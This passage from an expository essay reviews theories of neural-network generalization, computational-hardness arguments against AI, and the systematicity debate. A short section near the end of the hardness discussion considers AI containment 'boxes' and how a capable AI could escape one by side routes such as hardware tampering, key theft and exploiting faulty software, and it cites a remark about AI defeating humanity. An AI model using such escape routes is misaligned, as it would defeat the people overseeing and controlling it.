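The common functions were all simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. No program can calculate it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a measure based on data compression. They wrote each function as a string of 128 output bits and measured how repetitive the string was. The probability of a function with complexity K was at most about

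2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. A rough analogy is a monkey typing computer programs at random. A short program is much likelier to appear than a long one, so outputs with short programs are common.

This experiment showed that the bias exists, but not that it causes good generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether it does by varying the strength of the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. A network with a strong simplicity bias did well when the target function was simple. Starting the network with much larger random parameters weakened the bias, and its errors on simple targets rose sharply. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

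Mingard and colleagues found that even a large bias toward simple functions may not be enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average one, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually produced one of them. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancelled the growth in their number. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, describes the cancellation as exact.

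Another experiment excluded functions above a chosen complexity. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. So access to a huge number of bad functions does little harm if the learner rarely picks them. This is good evidence that the bias causes generalization, although the system is tiny.

A simplicity bias only helps if real tasks are simple in the same sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they are in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so the no-free-lunch theorem averages almost entirely over data with no pattern to find. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below their original size.

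Goldblum and colleagues also found signs that the bias is useful in many areas. They arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and trained image networks on them. The networks generalized well even though the data had no spatial structure. In other tests, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random parameters, also gave higher probabilities to simpler sequences.

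Simplicity explains only part of why networks generalize. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Inception and the fully connected network both fitted the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies were 86% and 51% respectively. Mingard and colleagues say they are explaining why large networks generalize at all, which they consider a separate question from why one design does better than another.

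### Does older theory already explain this?

Wilson argues that these results never required a new theory of generalization. The capacity bound above treats all functions in H alike, but an equally old kind of bound gives each function h its own weight P(h). The weights add up to at most 1, and the researcher must fix them before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

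true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If every weight is 1/|H|, this is the earlier bound. Giving simple functions larger weights improves their guarantees, however many complex functions the space contains. A function that compresses to C bits can have a weight of roughly 2^(−C). For a function that compresses to 1,400 bits, the added term is about ten percentage points with 50,000 examples.

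That is a very small file for a network with millions of parameters, but refined versions of the bound have given useful results. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that one such network's error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. The bounds are also looser for random labels than for true ones, because a network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed much.

Wilson's polynomial example makes the same point. Take a polynomial with far more coefficients than data points, and add a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x:

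loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty makes the polynomial almost straight. If the data are noise and the misfit counts heavily enough, the same polynomial uses its higher powers and fits the noise. In Wilson's tests, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, on three problems and at every size of training set.

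Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts leave a gap. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the small capacity of a class of functions to good generalization, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. How simple a function looks also depends on the language used to describe it, so bounds like Wilson's are useful only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the task.

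Both sides are partly right. Once a network has been trained and compressed, Wilson's bound is a real guarantee for new data from the same source, whether or not the world is simple. But it doesn't explain why a compressible function fits photographs. That depends on the structure of the data and the task, as it did with the curse of dimensionality. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of this structure may come from the way people collect and organize data.

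### Architecture or gradient descent?

Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Zhang and colleagues pointed to gradient descent. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Training could favour simple functions in deep networks in a similar way.

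Valle Pérez and colleagues instead credited the architecture, meaning the way the network's units are arranged and connected. Their networks favoured simple functions before any training, and networks trained by other methods often generalize almost as well as those trained the usual way. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with guess and check, drawing parameters at random until a network fit the training data. They found that such networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which Wilson accepts. It holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't.

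The volume hypothesis is also a counting argument, but it counts parameter settings instead of functions. A vast number of settings may produce the same simple function, while very few produce a given complex one, so the two ways of counting can lead to opposite predictions.

Later work suggests that gradient descent and architecture both matter. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared guess and check with gradient descent in networks of different shapes. They attributed the benefit of wider layers to gradient descent and the effects of depth to the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved for a simple setting that guess and check generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Peleg and Hein found no harm from width in their own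 random networks, so its effect may depend on the setting.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared the two methods on three architectures and two datasets. Gradient descent had a clear advantage when training data were scarce, but this advantage generally shrank as the data increased.

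## Computational hardness and combinatorial search

Another argument against machine intelligence is that even if a good plan, proof or set of network parameters exists, a program may take too long to find it because there are too many possibilities to search. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35^10, or 3 × 10^15, possible sequences for the next ten moves, counting both sides. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Researchers call this growth in the number of possibilities the combinatorial explosion.

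### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, spent two months surveying the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. His survey appeared with comments by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The report found that most researchers were disappointed with AI's first 25 years, and that one general cause was their failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows explosively.

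| Task | Lighthill's assessment in 1972 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s |
| Recognizing speech | Feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | Dictation software for ordinary speech went on sale in 1997 |
| Playing chess | Good club standard, but masters win easily | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
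| Proving theorems | The explosion quickly cancels any gain from faster computers | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |

Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when their designers supplied a great deal of knowledge about the problem. Chess programs used the computer's speed to look a few moves ahead, then scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had written. A new program by Terry Winograd could converse about coloured blocks on a table, but Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject.

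The survey reported a general view that nobody in the 20th century would build a broad system able to learn from a large body of knowledge, and it made no forecast beyond 2000. That forecast was correct. Lighthill was also right about Winograd's methods, which never scaled up. But such systems have since been built even though the combinatorial explosion remains, so it can't be what made them impossible before. Lighthill assumed that a program must either search blindly or rely on knowledge that people had written into it, which left out programs that learn where to search. The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

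### P, NP and reductions

Meanwhile, computer scientists were making the idea of an impossibly long search precise. A problem is in the class P if some program solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's length, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a program can quickly check that a delivery route visits every city and is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but finding such a route may be much harder.

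A reduction is a fast way to translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If satisfiability reduces to a scheduling problem, a fast method for the scheduling problem would also give a fast method for satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard, and researchers have since proved the same of thousands of other problems. Unless P = NP, no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so the instances that people care about may still be easy.

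### Training a three-node network

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest applied this theory to neural networks in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992). Their network has two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit turns on if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold, and in the central case the output unit turns on only if both hidden units do. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of training examples perfectly.

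Their proof reduces a known NP-hard problem to this one. In that problem, we have a list of people and a list of committees, and we want to split the people into two groups so that no committee falls entirely inside one group. The translation works as follows:

1. Give the network one input per person, which is 1 if the person is present and 0 otherwise.
2. Label the empty room yes, each person alone no, and each complete committee yes.
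3. If a network fits these labels, at least one hidden unit rejects each person alone. Put a person in group A if the first unit rejects them, and in group B otherwise.
4. A unit that accepts the empty room but rejects several people one by one must also reject them together, because their weights are all negative and add up. A committee inside one group would therefore get the answer no, which contradicts its label.

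Any network that fits the examples gives a valid split, and any valid split gives weights that fit the examples. A fast training method that always worked would therefore solve the committee problem quickly.

Blum and Rivest concluded that using simple networks was not enough to avoid the difficulty of training, and they gave an example in which a more powerful representation made training easier. They did not predict that neural networks would fail. In later practice, more powerful networks also proved easier to train. The theorem concerns a network with exactly two hidden units, whereas a network with as many hidden units as training examples can fit any consistent labels. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers that fitted even random labels.

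### The fear of local minima

A less formal argument was that gradient descent would get stuck in bad local minima. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that this belief was common in the late 1990s, when most of the field had abandoned neural networks. They reported that bad local minima are rarely a problem in large networks, and that training from different starting points nearly always gives solutions of similar quality.

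One explanation is that a local minimum must curve upwards in every direction. If each of N directions were equally likely to curve up or down, only one flat point in 2^N would be a minimum, and nearly all the rest would be saddle points. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues made this argument with a more realistic model of random surfaces. They also found that flat points with a high loss had many downward directions in the small trained networks they examined.

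Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed in 2018 that bad local minima are common when a small network learns to imitate another of the same size. Training got stuck much less often when they added one or two hidden units. In the same year, Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and no two inputs point in the same direction. Their proof requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is more than 10^28 units for 50,000 images. Real networks train well with far fewer units, so the theory explains only part of their success.

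Gradient descent does fail on some tasks, and parity is the standard example. But people were wrong to expect the same difficulty in the tasks they wanted networks to learn.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious hardness argument. It describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost. The data are perfect samples of situations and the behaviours people display in them, drawn from a distribution D. The paper also grants that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists.

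Ingenia must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, n is the maximum length of its description, B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display in s. A random guess succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. With n = 100, a margin of 1/n² is one hundredth of a percentage point. Ingenia's method may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

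The theorem is that no feasible method can do this. Its proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. A solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which. If Ingenia had a feasible method, the solver could treat x as a situation and y as a behaviour, run the method, and test the resulting algorithm on new pairs. An algorithm that beat chance would show that the pairs were predictable. The theorem depends on the conjecture that fast programs can't solve every problem in NP, even if they use randomness.

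Van Rooij and colleagues forecast that any system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like but whose performance cannot scale up to more complex situations.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that creating artificial general intelligence through machine learning would take such astronomical resources that the sun would die before it was done. Since engineers make AI systems in hours, months or years, they argue, these systems "cannot realistically" have people's ability to deal with situations across many domains. They say these decoys may be impressive, but careful tests can expose them. They also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories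 is intractable too.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy replied that the proof uses D in two senses. In the informal argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and Ingenia's method has to work on it. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on other distributions, in which case the solver can't use it. The proof therefore shows that some efficiently computable functions are infeasible to learn, which researchers already knew.

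The proof doesn't depend on any facts about people, so it would apply not only to "human-like AI" but also to classifying the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done well since 2012.

Repairing the proof would require precisely defining the distribution of human-like behaviour. The repaired proof would also have to cover learners whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy acknowledges that inductive bias plays no direct part in the existing proof.

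A defender could argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can carry out almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down. Without those notes, the task may be unnatural, since people couldn't predict the answer from such data either.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. But this restriction still allows outputs of cryptographic hash functions. The 2026 restatement relies on the theorem without discussing the objection.

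Another problem with the claim about the sun is that intractability describes how the computation required grows with n. The theorem doesn't give the amount required for any particular n, or a length at which real systems should start to fail. For the inputs people have tried, language models produce plausible human replies far more often than random text would, so they easily exceed the theorem's low standard. GPT-2 could process 1,024 tokens at a time, and current models can process hundreds of thousands without their performance falling to chance. This is evidence against the forecast, though it doesn't show that models match people in every domain.

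### Evolution as a counterexample

Guerzhoy also argues against claims of intractability by pointing out that a physical process has already produced organisms that speak. This does not strictly contradict any theorem, because one species is a single finite case and intractability concerns a series of cases of increasing size. It also gives little indication of how much computation is needed. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that animal nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations over the course of evolution, roughly 10^14 times as many as a training run of 10^27 operations.

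There is also a selection effect. We would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved even if such planets were extremely rare, because only those planets have anyone to ask how likely it was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012 and noted that fairly high intelligence evolved separately from our line in animals such as octopuses and crows. This suggests many of the steps were not flukes, although human language evolved only once.

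Children are a better counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues' argument than evolution is. A child learns to behave like other people within a few years, partly from examples of what they do. The inductive bias a child inherits must come from a genome of about three billion base pairs, which would fit in 750 megabytes. So a learner with the right bias can learn human behaviour from a feasible amount of data. Engineers may still fail to find a comparable bias, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

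### Go

In 1980 David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that deciding who wins the board game Go on boards of arbitrary size is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their theorem does not apply directly to the standard board, because its size is fixed, but that board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, too many to search exhaustively.

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, repeatedly explores lines of play from the current position. At each step it picks the move a with the highest value of

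Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated result of the lines that began with a, and P(a) is the probability the network gives to a before any search. N is the number of lines explored so far, n(a) is the number that began with a, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have done well and promising moves that the search has hardly tried. AlphaGo Zero explored only about 1,600 lines per move.

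AlphaGo Zero began with random parameters and played against itself. Training adjusted the network's suggested moves towards those that ranked highest in its search, and its estimates of who would win towards the final results. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Lighthill had described the scoring formula as the human contribution to computer chess, but AlphaGo Zero learned to score positions through self-play, given only the rules.

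Strong play in Go does not require finding the best move in every position, and AlphaGo Zero did not do that. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the opponent eventually beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games. One of the researchers, an amateur player, then learned to beat such programs without a computer's help. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Søren Riis describes similar blind spots in programs trained like AlphaGo Zero to play Nim, a children's game in which players take objects from heaps. These programs play competitively but miss the best move in many positions, even though Nim has a complete mathematical solution based on parities.

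### Finding proofs

A computer can check a fully written-out proof quickly, so deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP. For standard formal systems, the problem is also NP-hard. Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that if the problem could be solved in only about n or n² steps, a machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. Without the length limit, no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

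Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo use such results in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* to argue that resolving open questions is inherently difficult. They hold that AI's earlier successes did not weaken the argument, because those successes were a form of brute-force search.

The results of 2026, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are much harder to explain by brute force. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved during six months of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. Brute force is best suited to finding counterexamples, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

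This is consistent with the hardness theorems because mathematicians prefer questions connected to existing theory, where known methods and analogies can guide a search, to statements of a given length chosen at random. Since proofs are easy to check, a system can also try many ideas and keep those that work. The result refutes the forecast that the combinatorial explosion would keep machines from finding important proofs, but the 32 problems may have been the easier ones, and the count doesn't show that the other 68 will be solved.

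### Hardness assumptions can be wrong

Most claims of hardness rest on conjectures. A simple program can check in about n² steps whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no program can reduce the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis is that no program can reduce the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps by the standard method. Researchers used these hypotheses, through reductions, to argue that many other problems, including some in geometry and in comparing tree-shaped data, could not be solved much faster than by known methods.

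In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

The practical gain is negligible. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, and would halve them only once there were about 10^376 numbers. But hardness arguments that depended on the exponents being exactly 2 and 3 have lost their support.

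Both problems were already known to be in P, so neither result bears directly on P versus NP. In a 2019 poll by William Gasarch, 88% of respondents expected P ≠ NP. That conjecture has survived far more attempts to refute it, but it remains unproven.

### What hardness still rules out

If P ≠ NP, no system, however intelligent, can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly and quickly. The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of hardness to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as its human designers could design a mind only √2 (about 1.41) times as capable as those designers, or about 70% as capable as the AI itself.

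Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that real tasks rarely require exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations, out of roughly 10^386,500 possibilities. For 1.9 million cities, they found a route at most 0.05% longer than the best. Engineers can also change a task to make it easier, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow.

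Branwen adds that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two systems can face the same limit while one is thousands of times faster. Naam also holds computing resources fixed in his calculation, although a capable system might acquire more. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not fast solutions to NP-hard problems.

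These objections show that Naam's conclusion does not follow from complexity theory. An intelligence explosion still might not happen, because the difficulty of improving AI could grow faster than resources do. Naam's square law was an assumption, and only evidence about AI research could support or refute it.

Cryptography depends on a stronger kind of hardness, because its problems must be hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Trying every key of a standard 256-bit cipher at 10^18 keys a second would take more than 10^51 years. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but greater intelligence does not guarantee that there is one. The investment firm Pebblebed goes further and suggests using hard problems to build "boxes" that no intelligence could escape.

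The mathematics would be only one part of such a box. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by tampering with computers during shipping, stealing keys, tapping cables and exploiting faulty software. A very capable AI could likewise get around the hard problem without solving it.

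## Systematicity and the claim that networks cannot recombine ideas

Possible sentences, like possible chess games, multiply quickly as they get longer. Someone who knows 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs can form 100 billion sentences like "dogs chase cats", and hearing them all at one per second would take over 3,000 years. People understand almost any of them at first hearing, so they must work out the meaning from the words and their order. Critics have often claimed that neural networks can't do this. The best-known argument, from 1988, is for the weaker claim that a network's design does not guarantee or explain this ability.

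### Productivity and systematicity

Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences with finite means. A grammar provides it through rules that apply to their own output, so "the dog that chased the cat" can grow into "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and so on. Real speakers run out of memory and time, so the claim that human language is productive involves an idealization. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of modeling the mind as a neural network (connectionism), rejected that idealization. They pointed out that people can hardly follow even a short sentence such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved."

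Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted an argument that connectionists could not reject in this way. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned to systematicity, the property of a mind for which the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think its rearrangements. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Human thought is systematic in this way, and animal thought probably is too.
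2. This is no accident, so a theory of how the mind is organized has to explain why unsystematic minds do not occur.
3. A classical theory, in which the mind builds thoughts from symbols according to rules, explains it. Both thoughts have the same parts, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
4. A connectionist theory does not give thoughts parts of this kind. A network can have a unit for "John loves Mary" without having one for "Mary loves John".
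5. Connectionism therefore does not explain systematicity, unless the network implements a system of symbols. In that case the symbols provide the explanation.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although a network may be how the brain physically implements a classical mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared an unsystematic speaker to someone who learns a language by memorizing a huge phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. An unsystematic animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn called such minds "punctate" and were prepared to bet that none exist in nature.

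They made the same argument about inference. A network could infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store", yet fail when the premise also mentions Susan. In a classical theory, one rule for sentences joined by "and" covers both cases.

### Explaining behaviour and producing it

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a systematic network, for example by adding a unit for bRa whenever there is one for aRb, where R is a relation such as "loves". They objected that a theory also needs a mechanism that makes every mind systematic, and the only one they knew of was a classical architecture. They were trying to explain human minds and did not forecast what machines would be able to do.

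*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference between reproducing systematic behavior and explaining it with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A program that lists the four sentences behaves perfectly. But a list can hold any of the 16 possible selections from these sentences, including the empty one, so it does not explain why every speaker has all four. A grammar with two names and one relation does explain this, because it generates exactly these four.

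Some of the wording in the 1988 paper suggests a stronger claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that, on connectionist principles, gaps in a mind's abilities "should proliferate arbitrarily", which sounds like a prediction about how networks will behave. Later summaries have also blurred the difference. In the abstract of *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) attribute to Fodor and Pylyshyn the view that networks without symbols "cannot support" systematic thought, but in the main text they explain that the pair only denied that such networks guarantee it.

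The stronger claim also requires the premise that training does not tend to favour systematic networks over unsystematic ones. The overfitting argument relied on a similar premise, which turned out to be false. If a learner were equally likely to acquire any subset of the four sentences, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of acquiring them all. A learner with a bias towards short descriptions might learn the grammar and so acquire all four.

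### Smolensky's and Aizawa's replies

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists dismissed systematicity as spurious in their early replies, while others, such as Paul Smolensky, tried to explain it. Smolensky agreed that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbolic systems and that achieving it in networks takes considerable ingenuity. He proposed that a network could represent a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each bound to a role, such as subject or object.

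Simply adding up vectors (lists of numbers) for the words would not work, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would give the same total. Smolensky instead multiplied each filler vector f by its role vector r to form a table of numbers, then added the tables:

T = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ

Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "Mary loves John" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either table by the vector for the subject role gives the vector for the person in that role. The method also works when each vector has hundreds of numbers and no single number stands for anything recognizable.

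Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a classical symbol physically contains its parts, whereas the network contains only the total of Smolensky's sum, so the separate terms cannot cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that the solution still did not work. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presented the challenge as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it is no alternative to the classical theory.

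Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical theories do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a machine that builds sentences from symbols for people and relations. Its program allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John", so the machine is unsystematic even though its sentences are made of parts with fixed meanings. A classical theorist could add a rule that forbids such programs, but a connectionist could equally add a rule that forbids unsystematic networks.

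Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a symbolic system is unsystematic only if its rules include an extra restriction sorting names into those that can be subjects and those that can't, which makes the rules more complicated. This is a reasonable defence of the classical explanation, but it makes systematicity depend on a preference for simple rules instead of guaranteeing it. Training could give a network a similar preference.

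Eponon and colleagues argue instead that modern AI's failures to recombine ideas come from an architectural constraint that scale will not remove, and that techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning only patch a theory that does not require systematicity. Aizawa's point does not support this forecast, because if a design permits both systematic and unsystematic behaviour, training could produce either.

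### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

For years, researchers could not agree on whether any network had met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that quite a number of models had supposedly met it, but that it was generally unclear whether they had. Later tests used a simpler measure of behaviour called compositional generalization, which is a trained network's ability to give correct answers for new combinations of familiar parts.

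In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice and walk right", which a network must translate into sequences of actions. They trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best translated 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. They then removed every longer command containing "jump" from the training data, leaving the word only on its own. The networks still learned "walk twice" and "run twice", but the best translated only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands correctly. In another test, the best network correctly translated 20.8% of commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

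The networks did much better, with about 90% accuracy, when the command they had seen only on its own was "turn left". Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the networks had practised producing that action in many contexts. The result for "jump" shows that 99.8% accuracy on a random sample was poor evidence that a network had learned the rules.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, requires networks to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In one test, a noun such as "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test sentences. CFQ, published the same year by Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google, has about 239,000 questions to translate into database queries. Its hardest tests use the same words and rules as the training data, in similar proportions, but combine them as differently as possible. Conklin's *Information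 Structure in Mappings* (2025) cites all three benchmarks as evidence that performance drops substantially when familiar words appear in new contexts or longer sentences.

| Benchmark | Ordinary test examples | New combinations, early networks | New combinations, language models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% | At least 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 99.8% | 20.8% | At least 99% |
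| COGS | 96–99% | 16–35% | 99% |
| CFQ | Over 95% | Under 20% | 95% |

Some later progress came from special designs. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues scored 100% on SCAN with a network that controls a symbolic machine. Ordinary networks also improved. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81%, mainly by changing details such as when to stop training and how to represent word positions. The earlier score was partly due to how researchers had trained the networks.

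Denny Zhou and colleagues obtained the SCAN results for language models by giving an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that taught it to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in order, starting with the simplest. The same model scored only 16% on the longer sequences when asked to reason step by step without this method. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues extended the method to COGS and CFQ.

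These scores refute the claim that neural networks can't handle such combinations. They are weaker evidence that the model discovered the rules on its own, because people had designed how to break up the problem. The benchmarks had also been public for years, so the model may have seen parts of them in training.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a method called meta-learning for compositionality, which gives a network practice at learning many small languages. Each language has made-up words. For example, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue disc, and "blicket" an instruction to repeat the previous disc three times. "Fep blicket" then means three blue discs. Training works as follows:

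1. A program invents a language with four colour words and three words for rules.
2. The network receives a set of example phrases with their meanings, along with a new phrase to translate.
3. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct translation more likely.
4. The process repeats with other languages, in which the same words have different meanings.

The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 of these small languages. Its parameters stayed fixed during the final test, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input.

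Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who had no comparable practice. The people answered correctly about 81% of the time, the best-performing network about 82%, and GPT-4 58%. Some versions of the network, trained on typical human mistakes such as translating each word separately, made similar mistakes. The method also solved most of the SCAN tests, but not the one with longer sequences.

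Lake and Baroni concluded that their network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but their experiment could show at most that a standard network can behave systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not denied. Lake and Baroni did suggest that systematic behaviour might come from practice, since children may also get a great deal of practice at combining words and ideas.

### Failures on nearby phrases and rules

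Two studies in 2026 found that the network's behaviour was less systematic than its scores suggested. In June, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. They kept the example phrases from the original comparison with people, but asked the network to translate 100 other phrases. They repeated each test with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

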